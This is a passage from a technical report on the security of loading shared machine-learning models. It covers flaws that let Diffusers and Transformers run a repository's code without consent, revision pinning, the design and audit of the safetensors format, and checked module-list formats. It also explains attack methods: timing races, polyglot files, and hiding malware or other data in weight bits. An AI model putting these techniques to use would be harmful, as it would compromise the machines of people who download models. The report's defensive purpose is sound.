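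CVE-2026-44827 arose because the loading and checking functions handled a missing pipeline name differently. A user can name a custom pipeline when calling the loader, and if they don't, the variable for the name holds Python's empty value, `None`. The loading function added `.py` to this value and ran `None.py` if the repository had a file with that name. The checking function took `None` to mean that there was no custom pipeline. NVD's *CVE-2026-44827* confirms that an attacker could use this flaw with a standard-looking configuration file, and that the user only had to load the model in the normal way.

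The attack in CVE-2026-45804 exploited a gap between two requests. The library requested the configuration first and then the rest of the repository, taking the newest version each time. Someone who changed the repository between the requests could pass the check with a harmless configuration and then deliver one that called for custom code. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds. An attacker couldn't reliably target a particular user, but the owner of a popular repository could switch versions repeatedly and reach some of the people downloading it. Users who already had all the files on disk were safe, because the library did not make the second request.

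CVE-2026-44513 covers three more cases, which the GitHub user Vancir reported. In the first, the user took the model from one repository and the pipeline from another, and the check looked for the pipeline file in the wrong repository and found nothing. In the other two, the model was already in a local folder, so the loader skipped the download function, which contained the check. It would then run either a pipeline from the Hub or a Python file in the folder that defined one of the model's networks. An attacker who controls only the model files could use the Python file in the folder. The other two cases require the user to name the attacker's repository as the source of the pipeline.

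Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers fixed all of these flaws about six weeks after Zaban and Shani reported the first two. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the main change as moving the check to the step that loads the code. This design is better because the check will also cover any new route to that step.

### Code on disk before consent

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (VU#456290, 2026) describes a less serious problem. A repository can include a Python file that changes how a model generates text. Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of Transformers copied this file to the user's disk before asking for consent. The library didn't run the file without permission, but the file stayed on the disk even if the user refused.

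A Python file in the folder is harmless unless something imports it, but the folder is a cache, and the library takes code from it when loading models later. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, warns that a file left there could run during a later load that the user trusts. It gives no example of a successful attack. When CERT/CC published its note on 1 September 2026, Hugging Face had not provided a patch or a statement, and CERT/CC advised users to inspect or clear the folder periodically.

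### When a configuration file is declarative

Every configuration file selects code in some sense. For example, the value `qwen3` makes Transformers run its Qwen3 code. This is harmless because Transformers looks up the value in a table its developers wrote, so an attacker who changes it can only pick another entry. The kernel setting was dangerous because its value was an address where anyone could publish code. A configuration file is declarative only if none of its values can select code from outside the loader.

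*A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of configuration files on Hugging Face, had already warned that files meant for setting parameters can make a machine run unauthorised code if the loader does not validate them. The flaws of 2026 show that validation has to cover more than the obvious fields. The LightGlue file could change the user's permission, and `None.py` needed no unusual value in any configuration file. A loader that treats a repository as data must also prevent file names from selecting code.

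An allowlist would specify every permitted field and the type of value it can hold, such as a whole number for the number of layers. Hugging Face instead fixed the kernel flaw partly by blocking two named fields. Pluto objects that this works only if developers can foresee every dangerous field, including those they add in future. The fix also put a consent check in the kernel loader itself, so a value that reaches the loader through an overlooked field still can't make it import a stranger's package without consent.

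Allowlists have to be updated as new architectures add settings. This should be manageable for architectures built into the library, since the developers who add the code can list its settings at the same time. It is harder when a format lets its files name Python objects directly, which is how researchers have bypassed safe mode, the Keras counterpart of this flag.

### Pinning a revision

A user who reads a repository's code and then turns on the flag may run different code from what they read. Unless the user specifies another version, Hugging Face's libraries load the newest version of a repository, and the owner, or an attacker who steals the owner's password, can change the files at any time.

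For this reason, Hugging Face advises pinning, which means requesting a specific commit by passing its hash to the loader's `revision` setting. Pinning would also have stopped the timing attack on Diffusers, because both requests would have fetched the same version.

When Transformers downloads a configuration, it records the commit hash and tries to use it for the files that follow. Zaban and Shani found that some loading functions did not pass the hash on when they fetched Python code. If the owner had changed the code in the meantime, the library ran the new version. It printed a warning advising the user to pin a revision but didn't wait for a response. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw, which only affects users who have turned on `trust_remote_code`.

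Pinning helps less with `torch.hub`. According to PyTorch's instructions, users can specify a branch or a tag, and a published model can't be at an arbitrary commit. A repository's owner can move a branch or tag to different code.

Even a proper pin covers only the repository it names. If a model's code is in a different repository from its weights, the user has to pin the code separately. The code may also download further files when it runs. Siddiq and colleagues examined code on Hugging Face and found 3,803 unsafe downloads from the site, a category that includes downloads without a fixed revision. Pinning also can't help if the pinned version was already malicious.

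### How far consent flags can be trusted

The main argument for consent flags is that people need a way to use new architectures. If loaders refused all supplied code, model authors would probably tell users to download a script and run it themselves, without any check. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a case of this kind. The repository imitated an OpenAI release and included a Python script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. It was among the most popular on the site and showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Downloading the repository did not infect a machine unless the user ran the script, but no setting in a model loader could have stopped a user from running it.

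Leaving the flag off by default also doesn't inconvenience most users, since over 98% of the repositories on Hugging Face contain no code for it to block. The five bypasses were programming errors in particular versions, and none is known to affect current versions, so they don't show that a consent check can't work.

Pluto found that affected versions of Transformers still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix. Many users had little reason to update quickly, because the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability only in a single line about kernels, with no indication of its severity, and the CVE entry didn't appear until 81 days after the fix.

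A correct check also can't protect users who turn the flag on without understanding it. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions and code changes about consent flags. Some developers thought that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to read a model's metadata, and others confused it with pinning a revision. The posts can't show how common these mistakes are, because people who have no trouble with a setting rarely write about it. The security company Checkmarx also points out that users tend to trust what they read in a model's description, which the attacker writes if the model is malicious.

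Users can even consent to the wrong repository. The loader accepts a local folder or a Hugging Face repository name in the same argument, and the two can look identical. Developers often keep their own models in a folder called `checkpoints`. Checkmarx found that this account name was also available on Hugging Face and registered it before an attacker could. Otherwise, a developer who mistyped a folder's path might have downloaded a stranger's model with the flag already on, because they expected to load their own code.

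These problems weaken the flag's protection most when it is on. Turning it on amounts to installing software from the model's supplier, so it makes sense only if the user would install that supplier's software anyway. With the flag off and the library up to date, an attacker needs a new flaw. That is a considerable obstacle for the kind of attacker JFrog described. But researchers found five such flaws in a year, so a company that loads many models from strangers has good reason to also load them in a sandbox.

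The table applies the six properties to both settings. It assumes a current version of the library.

| Property | Supplied code allowed | Supplied code blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No code execution on loading | No. Importing the supplier's files runs them. | Yes by design, but the five flaws broke it in earlier versions. |
| No outside effects when run | No. The supplier's code runs each time the network processes an input. | Yes, as far as the architecture is concerned, because its code comes from the library. |
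| Memory safety | No. Python code can call functions that write to memory directly. | Dependent on the library and on the format of the weights. |
| Bounded cost | No. The code can use any amount of time or memory. | No. A configuration file can specify an enormous network. |
| Known origin | No. A commit hash fixes the content of the files but does not identify their author. | No, for the same reason. |
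| Expected behaviour | No. The code can change the network's outputs. | No. The weights can contain a backdoor. |

The setting blocks Python files shipped with a model, but it doesn't control how the loader reads the weights. A repository with no Python files can still store its weights as pickle, which can run code when loaded, so the setting is most useful together with a weights format that can't contain code.

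## Safetensors, a file that holds only weights

Safetensors is a weights format that can't contain code the loader will run. A file lists each tensor's name, shape and number type, followed by the numbers themselves. An outside audit in 2023 found no way to run code by loading a file, and the main loader has had no publicly confirmed vulnerability since. The format's main limitation is that it describes only the weights, so the user has to get the architecture from somewhere else. The weights can also hide other data, such as malware, but hidden malware does nothing unless another program extracts and runs it.

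### The layout of a file

According to docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the main loading library, a file has three parts:

1. The first eight bytes contain a whole number, N, which is the length of the header in bytes.
2. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON. For each tensor, it gives the type of number, the shape and two offsets, which are the positions where the tensor's data begins and ends.
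3. The rest of the file is the data, with the numbers of one tensor directly after those of another.

For example, suppose a tiny model has a 2-by-3 matrix and a 2-element vector, both made of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number takes up four bytes, so the matrix needs 24 bytes and the vector needs 8, for a total of 32 bytes of data. The header looks like this, with a line break added for readability:

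```
{"matrix":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},
"vector":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}
```

Without the line break, the header is 122 characters long. The library adds six spaces to reach a multiple of eight, so N is 128 and the file is 168 bytes.

| Bytes | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 128 |
| 8–135 | The header |
| 136–159 | The six numbers of the matrix |
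| 160–167 | The two numbers of the vector |

The offsets count from the start of the data, so the loader finds the vector at byte 136 + 24 = 160. It can read the vector without reading the matrix, which is useful when several processors each need only part of a large model.

The header can also contain notes, such as a description of the model, but the loader accepts only text there. Pickle files run code by naming a function or class for the loader to call, and safetensors has no field that does this.

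### What the loader checks

A malformed file could still cause harm if the loader did not check its header. The table shows the main checks in version 0.7.0 of the loader, whose source code is on docs.rs. Each example is a change to the 168-byte file above.

| Check | Example of a rejected file | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The header is no longer than 100,000,000 bytes and fits inside the file. | N is 10 billion. | The loader reads past the end of the file, or runs out of memory on a gigantic header. |
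| No two tensors overlap. | The vector's offsets are 16 and 24, inside the matrix. | A small file lists thousands of large tensors that share the same bytes, and fills the memory when a program copies each one. |
| There are no gaps between tensors. | The vector starts at 32 instead of 24. | Someone hides unrelated data between the tensors. |
| Each tensor's shape and number type match the length of its data. | The matrix has the shape 2,000 by 3 but still only 24 bytes of data. | A program trusts the shape and reads 24,000 bytes, most of them from outside the tensor. |
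| The size calculation does not overflow. | The matrix has 2³² rows and 2³² columns, and no data. | The true size is too big for a 64-bit number, so the calculation wraps around to zero and an impossible tensor passes the previous check. |
| The file ends exactly where the last tensor ends. | A ZIP archive follows the vector. | Another program opens the same file as something else. |

Together, these checks ensure that the tensors take up no more space than the file, so the user knows the limit before loading. But they don't limit the sizes set in `config.json`.

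### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face wanted to make safetensors its default format, but first it commissioned an audit from Trail of Bits, together with the AI research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-week review by two consultants, who read the code, ran automated analysis tools and wrote tests that saved random tensors, reloaded them and compared the results.

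The consultants reported ten problems. They rated three as medium severity, three as low and three as informational, and could not determine the severity of the last. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* states that the consultants found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution.

Several of the checks in the table exist because of this audit. Before the audit, for example, the loader did not compare the offsets with the length of the file or guard against overflow. It also ignored anything after the last tensor, so an attacker could append a second file and create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. One program might then load a harmless safetensors model while another loaded a backdoored Keras model from the same file. To demonstrate the problem, the consultants made their PDF report a polyglot that is also a ZIP archive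 containing four example files.

Another problem came from JSON, which has no firm rule for duplicate names. The main loader rejected headers with duplicates, but Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the second entry and a popular Go reader keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different weights from the same file, and a safety test run in one would not apply to the other.

Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten problems within about a month. The tenth was that the loader accepts tensors with no elements. The company tried to forbid them but had to reverse the change because PyTorch produces them in legitimate models. Hugging Face also kept JSON, although the consultants had recommended replacing it in the long term.

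A week is a short time for an audit, and no audit can prove that software has no flaws. The format's limited contents are a better reason for confidence. A loader that reads names, shapes and numbers does not need to call a function specified in the file, so an attacker would have to find a programming error.

### Flaws in converters and other loaders

Snyk's vulnerability database lists no known security issues for the *safetensors* Python package. The confirmed problems have been in the software around it.

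The audit finding of unknown severity concerned a script that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. The script opened the original pickle file without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code on the machine converting it. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message. In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that Hugging Face's online conversion service was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. TechHQ's *Hugging Face Safetensors vulnerable to supply chain attacks* reports that an attacker could hijack any model submitted to the service and send malicious pull requests (proposed changes) to any repository on the site. Converting a pickle file therefore requires the same precautions as loading it.

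Some programs have their own safetensors loaders, which may not make the same checks as the main one. The main loader is written in Rust, which normally stops a program that tries to read outside a block of data, so the missing checks in 2023 could cause crashes but did not expose memory. In C, the same mistake can let a program access whatever lies next to the data.

A user's report on Hugging Face, *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, describes such a case in a C loader. A 75-byte file lists a tensor of a million numbers but contains only four bytes of data for it. The loader checks where the data begins but not where it ends, so a program that relies on the shape reads almost 4 MB too much. Crucible, a project that publishes flaws in model loaders, lists three more in the image generator stable-diffusion.cpp. Its developers have since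 strengthened the code that reads safetensors and GGUF files.

Users have also reported possible flaws in the main loader that its developers haven't confirmed. One report, *Vulnerability Report*, describes how a header within the size limit can still list more than 100,000 tensors, which might slow down or crash a server. This is plausible, since 100 MB has room for over a million entries like those in the example. The tensors can also be empty, so an attacker wouldn't need to supply any weights.

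### How people adopted the format

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022, and it is now the default format for sharing models on the company's site. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the company transferred the trademark, the code repository and control of the project to the Linux Foundation in April 2026. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the project. They are also working with PyTorch's developers on using safetensors inside PyTorch, which could eventually reduce the number of new pickle files.

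Speed is part of the format's appeal. EleutherAI's 2023 announcement cited loading about 100 times faster than pickle on a CPU, but recent measurements show a much smaller advantage. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) tested both formats on 11 models and found that safetensors files were 1.24 to 1.87 times faster to read. For files of about 1 GiB or more, pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times faster to write. Safetensors' speed therefore benefits people who download models more than those who train large ones and save them often.

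Owners of older models were slow to switch. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated safetensors and changed in 2024. Of the 4,889 updates to model files in these repositories, only 418 added a safetensors file, and in 95.7% of those the owner had accepted a pull request from Hugging Face's conversion tool. Of the owners who used the tool, 98.7% also kept the old PyTorch pickle file. Transformers prefers safetensors when both are available, but other software may still load the pickle file.

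The researchers also examined 43,596 of the tool's pull requests across the whole site. Owners had merged 13.9% of them, while 83.5% were still open. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may distrust the tool or the format. Another likely reason is that anyone can request a conversion of any public repository, so many owners received a pull request they hadn't asked for.

Two of the researchers categorised 418 discussions from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face to find out what developers thought. Many were practical questions about loading or converting files, and one developer cared more about speed than security. Some developers reported that a model performed worse after conversion, which Casey and colleagues consider a possible threat to the integrity of the weights.

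The conversion is a more likely cause than the format, which can store the original numbers exactly. For instance, some networks use the same tensor in two places, and a PyTorch file can store it once under two names. Safetensors doesn't allow this because it bans overlaps, so a converter has to drop one name and rely on the library to restore the link. A mistake at that point would change the model.

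### What the file leaves out

The file doesn't specify how to use the matrix and vector in the example. They would fit a linear layer with three inputs and two outputs, which multiplies its input by the matrix and adds the vector, but they would also fit a layer that subtracts the vector, or one that replaces negative results with zero.

A safetensors file holds only weights, so the network's definition has to come from a library, usually through a configuration file like Qwen3's, or from the supplier's own Python code. If the user runs the supplier's code, a safe weights file gives little protection. Even when the definition comes from a library, the user still depends on the loader to prevent `config.json` from selecting untrusted code.

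### Malware hidden in weights

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for its rough magnitude and 23 for its precise value. Changing the last few bits barely affects the number, so an attacker can replace them with pieces of another file.

In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) replaced three of the four bytes in each chosen weight with malware and set the first byte to a value that kept the number small. They fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB version of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and lost no more than 1% in accuracy. None of the antivirus programs on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it.

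A safetensors loader would accept a file with malware hidden in its weights, because it checks the size and position of the data, and any combination of bits is a valid entry. But the loader only copies the malware into memory as numbers, and the network only multiplies and adds them, so the processor never treats them as instructions. For the attack to work, a separate program has to locate the pieces of malware, reassemble them and run the result. Wang and colleagues assume that such a program is already on the victim's machine.

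Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, also assume a small extraction program, which they suggest could come from a pickle file or from code shipped with the model. An attacker who can run that program can already run code, but the weights give them a way to deliver a large piece of malware that scanners won't recognise. A safetensors file gives them no way to start the extraction program.

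Users can also destroy hidden data without knowing whether there is any. The tool GrayShield (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) overwrites the low-order bits of the weights with a pattern unrelated to their previous content. In tests on four models, it replaced 19 of the 23 precision bits in the targeted weights. Attackers could then recover only about half of the hidden bits correctly, which is no better than guessing, even with error-correcting codes. The models' accuracy changed by less than 1%. The tests covered only 32-bit models with up to 125 million weights, and current language models often use 16 bits per weight, which leaves fewer bits to overwrite. The method also doesn't guarantee the removal of data hidden in the higher bits.

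Wood and Stringer instead change the order of the weights. If someone swaps the two rows of the example matrix, the two elements of the vector and the matching columns in the next layer, the network still computes the same function. Their method extends this to every weight in a language model. In every trial on the small model TinyLlama, it prevented the recovery of data hidden with three earlier techniques. Rounding errors altered the outputs slightly, but less than storing the weights at 8-bit precision did.

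The order of the weights can hide data. A matrix with *n* different rows has *n*! possible orders, so choosing one can encode about log₂(*n*!) bits. Five rows have 120 orders, enough for 6 bits. Wood and Stringer used this method to hide an image file, padded to 714 KB, in the language model Mistral 7B. They recovered it perfectly from a safetensors file, then removed it by shuffling the weights again.

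Foundjem and colleagues cite Model X-Ray, a detector that learns from a few examples to recognise models with data hidden in their low-order bits, but note that detectors do not remove the data. Overwriting and shuffling cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor, because both largely preserve the network's behaviour.

### Which properties safetensors provides

The table assumes the current version of the main loader.

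| Property | Safetensors |
|---|---|
| No code execution on loading | Yes. The file has no means of naming code, and the loader treats the weights as numbers. |
| No outside effects when run | Yes, as far as the weights are concerned. The architecture comes from elsewhere. |
| Memory safety | Yes by design, through Rust and the checks on sizes and offsets. Loaders in other languages have had flaws. |
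| Bounded cost | Largely. The tensors take up no more space than the file, but a header with very many entries may be slow to read. |
| Known origin | No. The format does not verify who published the file. |
| Expected behaviour | No. The weights can contain a backdoor. |

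## Networks described as lists of vetted modules

A safetensors file leaves out the architecture, so a fully declarative model also needs a description of how to use the weights. The strictest kind of description lists modules from a fixed allowlist, their literal settings, and how the modules connect. A loader can check the whole list before it builds anything, and can calculate how much memory and arithmetic the network will need. If the loader and the modules are correct, the file can't run code or affect anything outside the network. However, a network that needs an unlisted module won't load.

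Transformers comes close to this design when `trust_remote_code` is off, because a name such as `qwen3` then selects, in effect, one very large vetted module. A stricter format would use smaller modules and check every value.

### A three-module example

The following made-up file describes a small network that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers.

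```
{"input": 784,
 "modules": [
  {"id": 1, "type": "Linear", "in": 784, "out": 128, "from": 0},
  {"id": 2, "type": "ReLU", "from": 1},
  {"id": 3, "type": "Linear", "in": 128, "out": 10, "from": 2}],
 "output": 3}
```

The `from` field gives the number of the module that supplies the input, with 0 for the image. The first linear layer turns the 784 numbers into 128. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The second linear layer produces ten scores, one for each digit.

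The file contains no weights, but it determines how many the network needs. A linear layer with *n* inputs and *m* outputs needs *n* × *m* weights for its matrix and *m* for its bias vector. Each weight takes four bytes if stored as a 32-bit floating-point number.

| Module | Calculation | Weights | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear(784, 128) | 784 × 128 + 128 | 100,480 | 401,920 |
| ReLU | none | 0 | 0 |
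| Linear(128, 10) | 128 × 10 + 10 | 1,290 | 5,160 |
| Total | | 101,770 | 407,080 |

The weights themselves can be in a safetensors file with two matrices and two vectors.

### What the loader checks

A strict loader would make these checks in order:

1. **Syntax.** The description is shorter than a fixed limit and is valid JSON, with no duplicate names.
2. **Fields.** Each entry has exactly the fields that its type requires. An unknown field is an error.
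3. **Names.** Each type is in the loader's table of modules.
4. **Settings.** Each setting is a whole number within the range allowed for that module.
5. **Connections.** Each `from` value is lower than the module's own number.
6. **Shapes.** Each module receives as many numbers as it expects. If the second linear layer had an `in` value of 100, the loader would stop here, because ReLU produces 128.
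7. **Cost.** The weights, the intermediate results and the number of calculations are within the user's limits.
8. **Weights.** The tensors in the safetensors header have the names, shapes and number types that the description implies, with none missing or left over.

The loader reserves memory, creates the modules and reads the weights only after it has checked the description. If it created the modules first, a description with an enormous layer could crash the machine before the loader reached the cost check. The loader should also build the network from the copy of the description that it checked. If it reads the file again, an attacker may be able to swap the contents in between, as with the timing flaw in Diffusers.

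### Why the checks are enough

The argument for this design has four premises: the list of names is finite; the loader never turns a value from the file into an import, a file path or a web address; the connections contain no loops; and the modules are implemented correctly.

If the first two premises hold and the modules' setup code is correct, loading a network cannot run an attacker's code. Every type name matches an entry in a table that the loader's developers wrote, and every setting is a number. An attacker can therefore choose only which listed modules the loader creates, how large they are and how they connect.

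When a network runs, it can have outside effects only if one of its modules can cause them. Modules pass each other only numbers, so if each one only does arithmetic on the numbers it receives, any combination of them also only does arithmetic. An allowlist of Python functions cannot give as strong a guarantee, because permitted functions can pass each other objects that lead to forbidden functions. This is why allowing `getattr` in a pickle file is risky.

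| Property | Module list | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| No code execution on loading | Yes | A listed module accepts a function as a setting, and the loader looks the function up by name. |
| No outside effects when run | Yes | A listed module saves its results to disk. |
| Memory safety | Only if the loader and modules are correct | A listed module uses a number from its input as a position in memory without checking it. |
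| Bounded cost | Yes | The loader's formula for a module leaves out its temporary storage. |
| Known origin | No | The description does not identify its author. |
| Expected behaviour | No | The weights can contain a backdoor. |

### Calculating the cost in advance

The rule about `from` values guarantees that the network finishes. Each connection leads from a lower number to a higher one, so data can't return to a module it has already passed through. Each module runs once per input, and the number of steps inside it depends only on its settings and the shape of its input.

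The loader can therefore calculate the computation and memory needed without running anything. For one image, the two linear layers need 784 × 128 + 128 × 10 = 101,632 multiplications. The three modules produce 128, 128 and 10 numbers, which take up 1,064 bytes if the software keeps them all. The amount of work is fixed, although the time it takes depends on the machine.

A format can allow some repetition without losing this guarantee. The 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model has 28 layers of the same design, and a `repeat` field with a literal number would save writing them out. However, if repeats can be nested, a very short file with ten levels of 100 repeats can describe 10²⁰ modules, so the loader has to multiply the counts to find the total before it expands the list. A language model also repeats its whole calculation for every token, but the user's software controls that loop and can limit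 the length of the reply.

No similar calculation works for every Python program. Suppose a scanner could always determine whether a program will send data over the network. Someone could take any program that doesn't use the network and add a final line that sends a message. The new program would send the message only if the original part finished, so the scanner could also be used to determine whether the original program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, for all programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends his result to any property of what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others don't.

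The theorem means that any scanner will be wrong about some programs or fail to reach a verdict, though it can still judge many others correctly. The slides *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages* apply the same reasoning to input files, since data that controls what a program does is itself a kind of program. They recommend making inputs so simple that any file with valid syntax is also safe. A module list is restricted enough that adding up the computation each module needs shows whether the list will finish running and how much computation it will take.

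It is still very hard to determine whether the network behaves as its publisher describes. The digit network accepts about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different images (784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each), which is far too many to test, so a backdoor that responds to one unusual pattern could easily escape detection.

### Computing power and reach

The idea that simple inputs are safer comes from language-theoretic security, which treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language with a grammar. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that a system cannot be secured in practice unless its valid inputs are simple to parse. The paper regards computing power as a privilege, so a format should give whoever writes a file only as much as the task requires.

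Sassaman and colleagues give the example of SQL, a database language that became able to express any computation when its designers added a clause for recursive queries. Programs that accept SQL queries from strangers often try to filter out dangerous ones, but no filter can recognise every dangerous query. They instead recommend defining a small, safe subset of SQL for each application and rejecting everything else. A list of vetted modules is a similar subset for neural networks.

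Sassaman and colleagues also recommend that programs reading the same data interpret it in the same way, which applies to model loaders too. They describe a security certificate that contained several website names. One program read only the first name, while the Firefox browser accepted the certificate for every possible site. Programs can similarly disagree about a safetensors header that contains duplicate names. Such disagreements are less likely with a small format that has only one valid way to write each network.

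They also criticise the traditional internet engineering rule to be "liberal in what you accept from others", because each program then tolerates different mistakes. Transformers was similarly liberal in copying unrecognised fields from `config.json`, which made the kernel flaw possible. The second check in the list above takes the opposite approach.

Limiting a format's computing power is not enough to make it safe. Pickle programs have no loops, but a single function call can take over a computer. The danger comes from the functions and resources that a file can refer to. Sassaman and colleagues consider JSON close to ideal for exchanging structured data, but JSON syntax does not limit what a file can refer to, and the Keras file that named Python's program-launching function was valid JSON.

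A format's expressiveness therefore includes both its computing power and its reach, meaning what a file can refer to outside the network. Unlimited loops put bounded resource use at risk, even if the file can't refer to anything outside the network. If a file can refer to anything at all, all six properties are at risk, even without loops. The module list restricts both computing power and reach, which makes it safer than a format that is merely written in JSON. However, Digregorio and colleagues point out that allowlists need continual maintenance.

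### A setting that accepts a function

Some ordinary modules don't fit the design without changes. For example, the `activation` setting of PyTorch's standard transformer layer accepts either a name, such as `relu`, or any Python function. A file can't contain a function as a plain value, so the loader would have to find it by name or rebuild it from stored code. Either method would give the file's author more control over what code runs.

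The solution is to vet a narrower version of the module, in which the setting accepts only a few names that the loader looks up in another fixed table. A module that exists only to run a supplied function, such as Keras's Lambda layer, can't be narrowed this way, so the allowlist has to exclude it.

Tinker, a service for training models on remote computers, offers a similar choice for the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains that users normally select one by name from a predetermined set but can also write their own, which requires an extra pass through the model. Fireworks AI, which documents the same interface, states that a custom function runs on the user's machine and that only the resulting gradients (the directions in which to adjust the model) go back to the remote computers. With a custom function, each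 training step needs about 1.5 times as much computation and can take up to three times as long. This keeps users' code off the server, but it wouldn't help someone who downloads a model, because the unknown code would run on their own machine.

### A small module with an enormous output

An upsampling module enlarges an image by repeating its pixels or calculating new ones between them. It has no weights, so it adds nothing to the safetensors file, but its output can be huge. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers and takes up about 0.6 MB in 32-bit floats. If a file sets the module to enlarge the image 1,000 times in each direction, the output has a million times as many numbers and takes up about 602 GB.

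Limiting the enlargement setting would not solve the problem, because three modules that each enlarge the image by a factor of ten in each direction produce the same 602 GB. The loader has to calculate each module's output shape in turn through the whole network, which takes only a few multiplications and reveals the excessive size before the machine reserves any memory. The calculation must also guard against overflow, as the size check in safetensors does.

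PyTorch's FakeTensor system can already do much of this work. It runs a network on stand-in tensors that have a shape and a number type but no data. The research library NNsight uses it to detect errors early, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024). A loader that used it on an untrusted description would still have to check the results against a limit.

A module's memory use can't be calculated from its output shape alone, because the module may also need temporary storage. A simple implementation of attention compares every token with every other token and stores the scores. For 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion scores, which take up 40 GB at four bytes each, even if the module's output is far smaller. Each vetted module therefore needs its own formula for peak memory use. If users can submit inputs of different sizes, the software has to repeat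 the calculation for each new size.

### A bug in a vetted module

An allowlist might include an embedding module, which uses a table to convert tokens into internal representations. An attacker's description could give the table 1,000 rows while the tokenizer supplied with the model sometimes produces the number 5,000. All the shapes would be correct, but that value would be out of range. If the module is written in C and doesn't check the number, it will read memory far outside the table.

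The format can't prevent this kind of flaw, but it limits the number of places where one can do harm. Researchers can test each module with extreme settings and inputs, and the maintainers can narrow a setting's range or remove a module from the list until they have a fix. Supplied Python code has no fixed set of modules to test.

### An architecture that needs an unlisted module

A supplier may be able to build a new architecture from smaller modules on the list. For instance, the activation function SiLU multiplies a number by its sigmoid, a value between 0 and 1, so a supplier can build it from `Sigmoid` and `Multiply` if the list has no `SiLU`. The result may be slower, because each module typically has to write its output to memory before the next one can use it. ONNX takes this approach further by building networks from elementary operators.

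If the allowlist lacks a module that a network needs, the supplier has to wait until the maintainers add it and users update their software. Impatient users may run the supplier's Python code instead. Since few repositories ship their own code, a good allowlist would mainly inconvenience researchers working on the newest architectures.

### Who vets the modules

The maintainers of the library that implements the modules are the obvious candidates to vet them, since users already run their code. Besides looking for malicious code, the maintainers have to confirm that a module doesn't use files, the network or other programs, and that none of its settings accepts a function. They also have to define the permitted range of each setting and write the formulas for tensor shapes and resource use. Any later change to the module requires another review.

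The size of the modules affects how much work it takes to maintain the list. A list of complete architectures is easy to use but needs a new entry for every new architecture. Smaller modules cover more architectures with fewer entries, but maintainers must consider more combinations. Research groups and companies could keep their own lists, but then a model would load only for users whose list includes all of its modules.

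Central vetting also gives the maintainers control over which architectures are convenient to share. A busy team might take months to review a module that matters only to a small field. That delay is reasonable for a company that deploys established models, but a research group that changes its architectures every week would find it hard to accept.

### XGBoost: a closed format in practice

XGBoost is a widely used library whose models consist of decision trees instead of neural networks. Each tree compares input values with stored thresholds to choose branches until it reaches a number, and the model combines the numbers from all its trees. Digregorio and colleagues call this structure "closed" because the library already contains the code that every model needs, so the file only has to describe the trees.

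XGBoost's *Introduction to Model IO* describes the library's JSON format, which dates from version 1.0. UBJSON, a more compact binary version, has been the default since version 2.1. Both formats store the trees, the objective and some parameters, such as the number of input columns. The objective is the function that training optimises, and it also affects how the model converts the trees' total into a prediction.

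The format leaves out many training settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree. Prediction doesn't require them, but a group of computers training a model together needs them so that a machine that takes over can continue with the same settings. In XGBoost, the more complete record is called a memory snapshot, and the Python version saves it with pickle, so loading a snapshot from a stranger is as dangerous as loading any other pickle file.

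Pickle is mostly a convenience here, since the missing settings are also data. XGBoost can export its internal configuration as JSON and load it into a model from the same version of the library. A user could store this file with the model instead of using pickle, but it might not work after an update. XGBoost's developers promise that later versions will read saved models but make no such promise for snapshots.

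XGBoost's JSON format can't store an objective that the user wrote in Python, so the user must either pickle the model or supply the function again after loading. XGBoost's developers also invite users to submit useful functions for inclusion in the library. The developers then vet these functions, and the ones they include also work in other programming languages.

XGBoost also shows that a closed format doesn't guarantee memory safety or bounded computation. According to its documentation, users should load only JSON files that XGBoost produced, because others may cause "undefined behaviors and crashes". But someone who downloads a model can't reliably confirm which program wrote it. Decision trees also need a check for loops. If a damaged or malicious file listed a branching point as its own descendant, a program that followed the branches without checking might never finish. XGBoost stopped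 maintaining its published JSON schema, a formal description of the file's structure, and removed it in version 3.2, which makes it harder to write an independent checker.

### Shared models for research

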